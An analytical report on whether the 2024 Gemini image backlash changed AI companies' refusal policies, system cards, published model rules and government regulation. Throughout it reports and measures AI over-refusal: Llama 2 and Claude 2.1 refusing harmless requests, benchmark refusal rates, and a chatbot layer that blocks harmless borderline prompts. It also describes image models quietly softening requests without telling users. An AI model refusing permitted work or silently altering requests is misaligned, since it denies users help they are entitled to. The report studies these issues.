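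In October 2023 OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT to vary the people in DALL·E 3's images when a request didn't specify their traits. Yet in OpenAI's March 2025 comparison, 90% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were white and none were Black. A chatbot passed the requests to DALL·E 3 in that comparison, so the instructions should have applied if they were still in place. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, which tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, reported that prompt rewriting was still typical of image generators that spring. OpenAI may have weakened the instructions after the Gemini episode, or they may never have worked very well.

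The measurements differ too much to decide between these. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* found that DALL·E 3 drew mostly Asian people when given plain prompts about jobs, in the same year that OpenAI found it drew mostly white people. Different prompts, classifiers and sample sizes can evidently reverse the result for a single model. So Balestri's measurement of a 96.9% white share for GPT Image 1.5 does not prove that OpenAI gave up the gains it had reported ten months earlier.

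Adobe, at least, seems to have kept its approach. In 2025, Firefly still varied the people in its images so heavily that it made errors. Adobe had faced the least public pressure over this fault and seems to have changed the least. This fits the idea that public pressure matters, but a single case is weak evidence.

### Why OpenAI relaxed its refusals

OpenAI explained its changes to refusals more openly than its changes to variety. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behavior, published her reasons the week the new generator came out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

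Her first reason was humility. She wrote that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create, and that after every launch users found good uses the staff had not imagined. She also thought that OpenAI had been weighing the harms and benefits of restrictions wrongly. Broad restrictions feel safe and are easy to write, but a company tends to overlook the things people never make because a model refused, since it can't see them. Staff would ask whether better memes were worth the risk that someone would make a cruel one, and she thought it was unfair to require that small everyday pleasures be justified against a hypothetical worst case.

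In terms of the earlier cost model, Jang was arguing that OpenAI had given too little weight to what users lose from each wrong refusal. The Gemini backlash could have led to the same conclusion for a different reason, since a scandal increases what the company itself loses.

She and the system card set out several new rules:

- **Public figures.** OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures and let them opt out. Jang did not want OpenAI to judge who was important enough for special protection. Erotic, hateful and certain violent pictures of them remained off limits.
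- **Hateful symbols.** Users could generate a swastika, for example, in a critical, educational or neutral context, provided that the picture did not clearly praise an extremist cause.
- **Racial features.** The model had been refusing edits such as making someone's eyes "look more Asian" or making a person heavier. Jang wrote that these refusals unintentionally implied that there was something offensive about the features themselves.

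OpenAI still restricted some uses. It began refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and it did not let users edit photorealistic pictures of children. Jang described a general policy of caution with minors.

Jang never mentions Gemini, Google or the events of 2024. Her example about eyes comes closest, because the refusal itself was insulting, as it was when Gemini told users that a picture of a white person would reinforce stereotypes. But Jang attributed the lesson to OpenAI's own experience, and her other examples, such as memes and satire of public figures, have no close parallel in the complaints about Gemini. She also credited better technical tools. A ban on swastikas is less necessary if a model can distinguish a history lesson from propaganda. An executive would have little reason to cite a competitor's embarrassment in a launch post, so her silence doesn't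 rule out Gemini's influence, but the post is stronger evidence for the reasons she gave.

She expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards, and thought the accusation would be unfair to the research behind the change. Whether it is unfair depends on how much harmful output the new rules allow.

### What an extra layer of refusals costs

The 4o system card has unusually useful figures on unsafe output and over-refusal. OpenAI used filters to block suspicious prompts and check finished pictures, and ChatGPT could also decline a request before it reached the generator. OpenAI measured the results with the filters alone and then with ChatGPT's refusals added. A score of 1 would mean no unsafe output in the first column of figures and no over-refusal in the second.

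| Test | Protection | Share safe | Share not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by human red-teamers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Conversations by human red-teamers | Filters and chatbot refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated red-teaming | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated red-teaming | Filters and chatbot refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
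| Realistic prompts | Filters and chatbot refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

In automated red-teaming, the extra layer cut unsafe output from 3.1% to 2.5% and raised over-refusal from 10.1% to 17.0%. If both rates cover the same conversations, that is 6 fewer unsafe images and 69 more wrong refusals per thousand. The layer is then worth having only if an unsafe image is at least 11.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That threshold is about 5 for the human red-teamers' conversations and 1 for the realistic prompts.

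The spread shows how much the drawbacks of caution depend on who is asking. Red-teamers deliberately write borderline requests, which are the hardest for a chatbot to judge. On more realistic prompts, the extra refusals did little harm but had almost no benefit. The share of unsafe output was higher on these prompts, at around 7%. OpenAI drew them from across its safety categories to represent what users really send, but it did not explain the higher figure.

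The trade-off was worst for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, the category that includes pictures of Nazis. On the human red-teamers' prompts, the chatbot's refusals cut unsafe output in this category from 8.6% to 4.8%, but raised the share of acceptable requests that were refused from 8.3% to 20.5%. A user who wanted a picture of a German soldier for a school project could therefore still have been refused, a problem Gemini had also had, even after OpenAI had written a rule allowing such requests.

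OpenAI described the chatbot's refusals as a first line of defence in the released product. It therefore kept a layer that it knew would block many harmless borderline requests, even though it advertised the launch as a gain in creative freedom. The card shows the effect of that one layer on harmless requests, but OpenAI published no scores for DALL·E 3 on the same tests. So although the written policy clearly changed, the card can't show whether the new product refused less than the old one.

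### The system cards of 2026

OpenAI no longer publishes some of the figures that would be most useful for this comparison. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a test with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. In standard mode, the generator made a forbidden picture 22.0% of the time. OpenAI's filters caught 96.1% of these, so 99.1% of all results were safe. In a slower mode that reasons first, the generator made forbidden pictures 6.7% of the time, and 99.2% of results were safe after filtering. The card has no figures for over-refusal, variety or historical accuracy.

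The reasoning mode's figure is lower because its training teaches it to turn a harmful request into a safe one. That is better than a flat refusal when the request really is harmful. But a user with an acceptable request might also get a milder picture than they asked for without being told, and a count of refusals would not include such cases. Some of the anger at Gemini had come from the suspicion that it was quietly changing what people asked for.

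OpenAI compared two newer models with Images 2.0 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026:

| Model | Safe picture made | Unsafe picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The rise in safe pictures and the fall in blocking are statistically significant, though OpenAI did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. None of the falls in the last column is significant. Blocking fell more for hateful content, from 16.9% with Images 2.0 to 11.9% with Sunburst and 10.1% with Flare, while the share of unsafe pictures shown stayed at 0.36% for all three.

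However, OpenAI intended all of these prompts to produce forbidden pictures, so the results don't show what happens to harmless requests. One group of test prompts, covering things OpenAI says it should protect against, includes religious figures and religious satire, although in 2025 OpenAI named satirical speech as a benefit of allowing pictures of public figures.

The cards are also hard to compare. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures on 0.9% of prompts in the April test and 1.64% in the September test, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading. Google at least reports in its recent model cards whether a text model's unjustified refusals rose or fell. OpenAI doesn't report this in its two image cards from 2026, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the freedom Jang described in 2025 has grown or shrunk.

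## Did chatbots refuse less because of the Gemini episode?

Several companies' chatbots refused fewer harmless requests in the two years after Google's pause, but the episode probably explains little of that change. Users and researchers were already complaining about refusals in 2023, and some companies had begun to reduce them by January 2024. Google had the most reason to fear another backlash, yet its next models refused more. The episode is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's decision to publish the rules its models are meant to follow.

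### How to recognise an influence

AI companies rarely admit that a scandal changed a product, especially a competitor's scandal, so most of the evidence is indirect. Timing is the easiest thing to check. Nobody could have reacted to the Gemini images before late February 2024, but a model's release date doesn't reliably show when its developer made the decisions behind it. Meta seems to have changed its image generator over a weekend, whereas training a new model to refuse less usually takes months. If refusals were already falling, the episode had an effect only if they then fell faster than they would have anyway.

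The reasons companies give are also worth something, especially in technical papers, which tell other researchers what problem a method was meant to solve.

If fear of a similar backlash made chatbots refuse less, refusals should have fallen most at Google. Refusals about race, history and politics, the subjects that caused the anger, should also have fallen further than refusals about drugs or weapons. The case for Gemini's influence is weaker if other causes explain the same changes as well or better.

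### Complaints in 2023

Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download, in July 2023. Its chat version refused to answer some obviously harmless questions. When a user asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned them about a "harmful and illegal request".

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this fault with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word harmlessly, as in killing time at an airport. Others ask about violence in a video game, a painful historical event or the private details of a fictional character. Another 200 prompts are slightly altered to make the request unsafe, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. These show when a model does well on the safe prompts because it agrees to everything.

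The researchers read and labelled every answer themselves. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if the model both refused and helped, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time and then suggesting ways to do it. These are the results for the safe prompts:

| Model | Full refusals (%) | Partial refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Meta's original instructions | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 without them | 14.0 | 15.6 |
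| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

GPT-4 also refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, so a model in 2023 could already refuse harmful requests while answering most harmless ones. Most of GPT-4's mistakes involved fictional characters, such as a request for James Bond's social security number. Mistral 7B answered nearly every safe prompt but also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

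Röttger and colleagues concluded that models reacted more to particular words and phrases than to what the user meant. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed something violent in a safe setting, even though it usually recognised the setting.

Those instructions were a *system prompt*, text that a developer places before the user's message to guide the model. Meta stopped recommending it after Röttger and colleagues published an early version of their results and other people complained. So criticism from researchers and users had led a large company to loosen a safeguard before the Gemini episode, without a major scandal. Mistral moved the other way after the same researchers sent it examples of unsafe answers. It added a note saying that the model was deliberately unmoderated, and offered safety instructions for people who wanted them.

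Anthropic's Claude 2.1 attracted similar complaints. A 2023 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News was about its refusal to "kill" a Python process. "Kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a running program.

OpenAI had also been reducing refusals before the Gemini backlash. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) later tested three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on about 1,000 difficult but harmless prompts. The March 2023 version refused 57.4%, the June 2023 version refused 38.4%, and the January 2024 version, from a month before the complaints about Gemini's pictures began, refused 12.7%. The January version also refused only 62% of toxic prompts, so at least part of the drop came from OpenAI making the model less likely to refuse prompts in general, including harmful ones.

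### Claude 3 and Llama 3

Anthropic announced the Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, eleven days after Google's pause. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with ‘near-human’ capabilities in some areas* (2024) reported the company's claim that the models rejected fewer requests than Claude 2.1. Readers that week could easily have taken this as a response to the Gemini backlash.

Anthropic released Claude 3 eleven days after Google paused Gemini's images of people, too soon for the backlash to have caused the new models' drop in refusals. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical document published with the models, describes work that must have started much earlier. Anthropic had collected harmless queries that customers and users reported Claude 2.1 refusing, made them into a test, and used it to make targeted improvements. It had also measured refusals on WildChat,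 a collection of real chatbot conversations that contains both toxic and ordinary requests. The document's discussion of refusals does not mention Google's pictures. The backlash may have encouraged Anthropic to advertise the improvement more prominently.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reported that wrong refusals on XSTest fell from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models. The two smaller models did worse than Opus. Cui and colleagues found a smaller drop in refusals on the difficult prompts in OR-Bench, from 99.8% with Claude 2.1 to 91.0% with Opus. They had considered using Opus to help decide which prompts were harmless, but rejected it because its judgements were too conservative.

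Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, about eight weeks after the pause, and reported that it refused harmless requests much less often than Llama 2. Cui and colleagues confirmed this, finding that refusals on their difficult prompts fell from 96.0% for the largest Llama 2 model to 37.7% for the largest Llama 3 model then available. They attributed the fall to the usual trade-off, since the newer models also answered more toxic prompts.

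Meta could have adjusted the final stage of training in eight weeks, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence from the Gemini episode. But Meta already knew that Llama 2 refused too many requests. It had been hearing about the refusals since 2023, including one to say where to buy a soft drink, and had changed its recommended instructions because of them.

### Calls to publish the rules

Some critics of Gemini asked for fewer refusals. Newton argued in Platformer that companies were losing users' trust by trying so hard to avoid embarrassing answers, and the article's subheading said it was time to loosen chatbot guardrails. Others, including the programmer John Carmack, instead called on AI companies to publish the rules governing their models' behaviour. Users could then judge whether Gemini's diverse soldiers were a mistake or a policy, which nobody outside Google could tell in February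 2024.

OpenAI did roughly this in May 2024, when it released the first draft of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The Verge Today listed three general principles from the draft: models should help developers and users, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. The draft's firm rules included obeying the law and protecting people's privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* also listed default behaviours, such as assuming that users have good intentions, taking an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind.

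There is some evidence that the Gemini episode influenced this decision. In an interview for the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a public process for defining how a model should behave, with explanations of the difficult cases. He seems to have been answering a question about Gemini, and Metacast's *#419* (2024) dates the interview to 18 March 2024, less than four weeks after Google's pause. When the Model Spec came out, Altman wrote that it would be useful to be clear "when something is a bug vs. a decision", according to *OpenAI's Model behavior Spec, RLHF transparency and personalization questions*. Almost all the evidence against Gemini had been screenshots, and the same commentary quotes Joanne Jang as saying that principles are easier to debate than "hyper-specific screenshots".

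None of this shows that OpenAI would have kept its rules private without the Gemini episode. Anthropic had already published most of Claude's training principles in May 2023, so the idea was not new. OpenAI described the Model Spec as a continuation of its existing work on safety and on involving the public in decisions about model behaviour. The Verge Today's comparison with Gemini's Nazi soldiers came from its reporter, not from OpenAI. Most likely, some people at OpenAI already favoured publishing the rules, and Google's embarrassment helped them win the argument or win it sooner.

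Publishing rules also does not necessarily make a model refuse less. The first Model Spec barred models from providing dangerous information or sexual content, so it explained many refusals without removing them. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that a developer could respond to public criticism by rewriting its specification without changing how its models behave. It therefore proposes that companies regularly report how well their models follow the published rules.

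### Politics and permissiveness in 2025

OpenAI went further in a revision of its Model Spec published on 12 February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to "intellectual freedom", which it described as people's freedom to explore and debate controversial subjects without arbitrary restrictions. Models should still refuse requests such as one for detailed bomb-building instructions, but should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. OpenAI also intended the revision to list every reason its models should refuse a request.

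This is much closer to what Gemini's critics had asked for. OpenAI gave several reasons for the changes, including feedback on the first version, alignment research and experience with real users, but did not mention Gemini. Some of the changes came from pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a later OpenAI account, again attributes the Model Spec's development to users' needs, more capable models and public feedback.

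But OpenAI (2025) did name reputation as a general concern. One of the three goals in the revised Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The company therefore openly let the risk of scandal shape its models, although this concern could justify either more refusals or fewer.

The revision came almost a year after Google's pause but just over three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. His allies had long accused technology companies of censoring conservatives, so a company worried about the new administration would have had good reason to promise political neutrality that month even without the Gemini episode.

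Meta addressed politics more directly when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. It said leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted to remove this bias. Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of Meta's test questions on such topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also said the new model showed a strong political lean about as often as xAI's Grok. This concern closely matches the complaints about Gemini, but Meta described the bias as an industry-wide problem and compared Llama 4 with Grok rather than Gemini.

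### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a new way of training models to handle risky requests. Earlier models had learned to answer a prompt fully if they judged it safe and to refuse it otherwise. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this approach fails when the user's intent is unclear.

One example is a question about the electrical current and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user might be preparing a firework display or building a bomb. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full specifications when the question was phrased like an engineering problem, but refused when the same request sounded slightly more sinister. The safeguard wrongly depended on how the request was worded, since the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

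*Safe completion* trains the model to judge its own answer instead. The training has two main stages:

1. **Learning from examples.** OpenAI gives a reasoning model a risky prompt together with the relevant safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and writes an answer, and a second model removes the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the reasoning and answers that remain, but shows it the prompts without the policy, so it has to learn the policy itself. The new model learns to choose between a direct answer, an answer limited to safe general guidance, and a polite refusal that suggests alternatives.
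2. **Learning from rewards.** The model writes new answers, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1. One score, *s*, measures safety, and the other, *h*, measures helpfulness. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. OpenAI multiplies the scores to get the reward, *r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that complete wiring instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the relevant safety standards and how to consult a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can.

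OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity at the same time. The test became whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the prompt was a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new test, a model may describe the common methods of car thieves in broad terms but not give a usable guide.

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the training by comparing two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe completions. Outside reviewers judged their answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illegal behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released with the new training, also beat o3 on both measures, but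 the two models differed in many other ways.

This is good evidence that the model got better at judging what it can safely say, since it became more useful without becoming less safe. It is less clear that the method reduces refusals. On the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give the specifications that o3 had provided, and offered general guidance and a checklist instead. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents this as the right result, but a benchmark that counts refusals might well score it as worse.

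The stated reasons for the method have little to do with the Gemini episode. Yuan and colleagues were mainly concerned with biology, cybersecurity and other fields where the same facts can help a student or an attacker. They wrote that flat refusals had suited early models such as GPT-4, but newer reasoning models could handle finer distinctions. They also drew on research from before Google's pause, citing XSTest when describing the choice between excessive caution and dangerous answers.

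### What the refusal rates show

OR-Bench is the most useful source for the months around the Gemini episode because it applied one test to 32 models from eight families. Cui and colleagues began by having a language model write toxic prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was really harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including hate, privacy and violence. The researchers then selected about 1,000 of them that at least three leading models had refused. The refusal rates on this difficult set are percentages:

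| Developer | Released before the pause | March to May 2024 | June to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024: 12.1 | GPT-4o: 6.7 | GPT-4o, August version: 13.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 99.8 | Claude 3 Opus: 91.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 96.0 | Llama 3 70B: 37.7 | Llama 3.1 70B: 3.0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 9.7 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 88.0 | Gemma 2 27B: 62.0 |

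Google's newer models refused more harmless prompts, the opposite of what we would expect if the scandal had pushed the company to loosen its safeguards. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about nine times as many harmless prompts as Gemini 1.0 Pro, though it also became much better at refusing toxic ones. The refusal rate also rose in Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, from 26.3% for the first 7B model to 62.0% and 80.0% for two versions of Gemma 2. Google had begun work on Gemini 1.5 before the backlash, so the rise was probably not a reaction to it. But the company had months to reverse the rise, and it later said that its Gemini 2.0 models still refused too much.

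OpenAI's models barely changed overall between January and August 2024. They already refused few of these prompts, so their refusal rate had little room to fall. Anthropic's and Meta's models changed the most, and they had also drawn the most complaints about refusals in 2023. This pattern fits a response to the companies' own users better than a response to Google's scandal.

Results for individual subjects don't suggest a Gemini effect either. Refusals in the hate category, which would include most of the prompts about race, fell from 94.3% with Claude 3 Opus to 61.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller drop than in the whole set. Between Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, refusals changed more in the hate category than overall, but less than for harassment or deception.

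The table exaggerates some of the differences. The difficult set contains prompts that leading models refused, presumably including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so those models do badly partly because the prompts were selected using their refusals. This didn't affect models released after the researchers built the set. The set also seems to have changed. The hate percentages for earlier models fit a total of 71 prompts, while those for models released from June onwards fit a total of 54. The fall from 91.0% to 43.8% for Claude therefore probably overstates the improvement, though Cui and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 also showed an improvement.

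Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across all the models. Most companies in this period were making the same trade-off between refusing toxic prompts and answering harmless ones. The Llama 3 models refused less partly because they were less strict. GPT-4 was an exception, as it refused few harmless prompts but more toxic ones than the last version of GPT-3.5 did.

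SpeechMap's controversial prompts are closer to the subject of the Gemini complaints. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's models had become more likely over time to refuse the benchmark's political prompts, with a slight reversal in GPT-4.1. Grok 3 was the most permissive model tested. If the Gemini episode had led OpenAI to answer political questions more freely, the effect should have appeared on SpeechMap well before spring 2025.

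### Why the scores don't form one trend

XSTest results from 2023, OR-Bench results from 2024 and the companies' own figures for their latest models can't be combined into a meaningful trend. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the safe prompts on XSTest and 91.0% on OR-Bench's difficult set, so a line joining the two tests could show refusals rising tenfold without any change in the model. By 2024, XSTest had also become too easy to be much use, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its safe prompts properly.

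The tests also measure different things. Röttger and colleagues read each answer and recorded partial refusals separately. Cui and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases in answers to the full set of 80,000 prompts, and had GPT-4 judge the answers to the difficult prompts. In their safe-completion research, OpenAI's researchers scored safety and helpfulness instead of counting refusals. Google's recent figures for unjustified refusals only compare one model with another.

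The same model can give very different results under different instructions. Cui and colleagues ran their main test without a system prompt. When they added one telling the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 55% more of the harmless prompts. A company can make its chatbot far more or less cautious than it was in these tests by adding a few sentences that users never see.

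### Other explanations

User complaints are the best-documented reason chatbots refused less. Anthropic built a test from them, Meta dropped its Llama 2 instructions partly because of them, and OpenAI said it had acted on requests for its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. The complaints also explain why companies reduced refusals about programming, video games and fiction, topics unrelated to the anger at Google.

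Competition would have made user complaints harder to ignore. By late 2023, a developer annoyed by Llama 2 could download a Mistral model that refused almost nothing, and xAI had launched Grok with a promise to answer questions that other chatbots rejected. A company that lost customers this way would have had reason to loosen its models even without press coverage of refusals. There is less direct evidence for this than for the effect of user complaints, because companies seldom say they changed a safeguard to match a rival. The clearest example of such evidence is Meta's comparison of Llama 4 with Grok.

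Better training made it easier to reduce wrong refusals without letting through more harmful answers, and a company that can do that has reason to do it even without a scandal. This is the most convincing explanation for safe completions, and it probably contributed to GPT-4's good results in 2023 too.

US politics best explains the language AI companies used in 2025. OpenAI promised intellectual freedom and Meta admitted a left-leaning bias within three months of Trump's inauguration, and both statements concerned the subjects his supporters cared about most. Trump didn't issue his executive order on ideological bias in AI until July 2025, so neither company was complying with it, though both could have anticipated something like it.

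However, Gemini's pictures of Black Nazis and a female pope gave conservatives a simple, memorable example of what they thought was wrong with AI. If that example strengthened the demand for political neutrality, the episode could have influenced OpenAI and Meta a year later, even if nobody at either company was consciously reacting to Google's mistake. This is plausible but very hard to test, because conservative politicians had been accusing technology companies of bias for years and would probably have made similar demands anyway.

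### How much was due to Gemini?

The Gemini episode almost certainly had no effect on Claude 3 or the fall in GPT-3.5's refusals, since the work on both came first. Llama 3 could have received some late adjustments in response, but Meta's earlier trouble with Llama 2 is enough to explain why it refused less. The episode probably had little influence on safe completions, which address a different problem and for which OpenAI's researchers gave detailed technical reasons.

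The Model Spec of May 2024 is the most likely case of direct influence. Altman's proposal came within weeks of the pause, and he and Jang both defended the document as a way to settle arguments like the one over Gemini. The episode probably affected when OpenAI published its rules, and perhaps how it explained them, more than whether it published them at all. It is reasonably likely to have influenced the political promises of 2025 indirectly, but the change of government was probably a much larger cause.

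An effect large enough to explain the fall in refusals across the industry should have been visible at Google in 2024, but Google's models were refusing more that year. These measurements could all have missed a small effect on refusals in general. Managers who had watched Google's embarrassment may have approved a looser filter slightly more readily, or asked for one more test of harmless prompts before a launch, and neither decision would have left a public record.

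## How did governments use the episode?

Politicians in the United States and India took up the complaints about Gemini within about a week of the pause. Republicans in Congress suspected that the Biden administration had pushed Google to adopt its safeguards, while an Indian minister threatened Google because Gemini had answered a political question too freely. The pictures had their largest official effect in July 2025, when President Trump used them to justify an order governing which AI models the US government may buy.

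### Congress looked for government pressure

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Ohio Republican Jim Jordan, was already investigating whether officials had pressured social media companies to remove lawful speech. In early March 2024, Jordan extended the inquiry to Gemini and asked Alphabet for documents about the chatbot, including any communications with the executive branch. The First Amendment restrains the government and leaves a private company free to give its chatbot a political slant, so to show a constitutional violation, Jordan needed evidence that officials had coerced Google.

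That December, according to its list of reports, the House Judiciary Committee published a report alleging in its title an "Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech" by the federal government. On 13 March 2025, Jordan wrote to AI companies about what the committee calls "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure". Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* named sixteen recipients, including Alphabet, Adobe, Meta and OpenAI. Jordan wanted five years of communications with the previous administration about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget called these demands subpoenas, but the committee lists them as letters. The committee had subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier about an alleged censorship campaign with the Biden administration.

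The sixteen companies are the same ones that signed the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments in 2023 and 2024, which included research on avoiding harmful bias. The administration had therefore openly encouraged this kind of work, but this fell well short of coercion, and the developers had started earlier for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, announced that it was diversifying DALL-E 2's output a year before the first companies signed.

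The committee has not published evidence that officials shaped Gemini's pictures. It published its December 2024 report before asking most of these companies for their communications, which suggests it did not yet have them. As of August 2026 it had listed no later report on the Biden administration and AI, although it had since published reports on other subjects, including free speech in Brazil and sports broadcasting. It may hold documents it has not released, but Jordan had a strong incentive to release any damaging ones.

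Jordan had meanwhile turned his attention abroad. In November 2025 he subpoenaed Sam Altman for information about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) alleged that the European Commission had used more than 100 closed-door meetings to press social media platforms to change their global rules. A month later Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that his subpoenas covered their communications with European regulators, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). These inquiries concern who may set rules for American companies and have little to do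 with why Gemini produced the images it did.

### India asked for more control

In late February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. The Wire reported that Gemini "said yes" but was evasive when asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Other reports described the answer more carefully. According to Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*, Gemini replied that Modi "had been accused of implementing policies" that some experts called fascist. Nover's *A warning from India* added that Gemini cited the Hindu nationalist ideology of Modi's party, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities.

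A journalist pointed out the answer to Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology and a member of Modi's party. He replied within 12 hours that Gemini had directly violated India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of the criminal code.

On 1 March, shortly before India's general election, his ministry issued an advisory to AI companies and online platforms. Its main terms, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, required companies to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Companies also had to label synthetic media and ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections.

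The ministry replaced the advisory two weeks later, dropping the permission requirement and the status reports it had demanded from platforms, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Companies still had to label untested or unreliable models and keep people from using AI to produce unlawful content. The first version had left important terms undefined, including "untested" and "Indian Internet", so companies could not easily tell which products needed permission.

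Gemini was probably not the only reason for the advisory. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* describes the March advisory as a continuation of one from December 2023, two months before the Gemini exchange about Modi. But the ministry acted days after Chandrasekhar's threat, and the advisory's terms on bias and elections fit his complaint well.

American critics had objected that Gemini would draw a Black couple but not a white one. Indian critics also complained of unequal treatment, since Gemini had judged Modi more freely than it judged foreign leaders. A developer can fix unequal treatment by answering all such questions or by refusing all of them. Chandrasekhar's threat of prosecution made refusal much safer for Google, because it raised the risk of giving an unwelcome answer without changing the risk of wrongly refusing.

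Google had already announced Gemini's limits on election questions in December 2023, but the Indian minister gave it a good reason to keep them. During the backlash, Google faced Americans who were angry that Gemini refused too much and an Indian government that wanted it to say less.

### Trump's order of July 2025

Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) on 23 July 2025. In its purpose section, he called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI" and gave three examples. The first was "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The second was "another AI model" that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but would do so for other races. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not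 misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Trump did not name a company, but all three examples match complaints about Gemini from February 2024. He wrote of "another" model and "yet another case", which made the problem look more widespread than his examples show. He could have cited Adobe or Meta, whose generators made similar errors.

In the order, Trump also alleged something Google had not conceded, that the developer had trained the model to prioritise DEI "at the cost of accuracy". Raghavan had blamed tuning that overlooked cases where showing a range of people was wrong. Both accounts describe a deliberate safeguard, but in Trump's version the developer knowingly accepted inaccurate images.

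The order allows agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first is *truth-seeking*. When users want facts or analysis, a model must be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The other is *ideological neutrality*. Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

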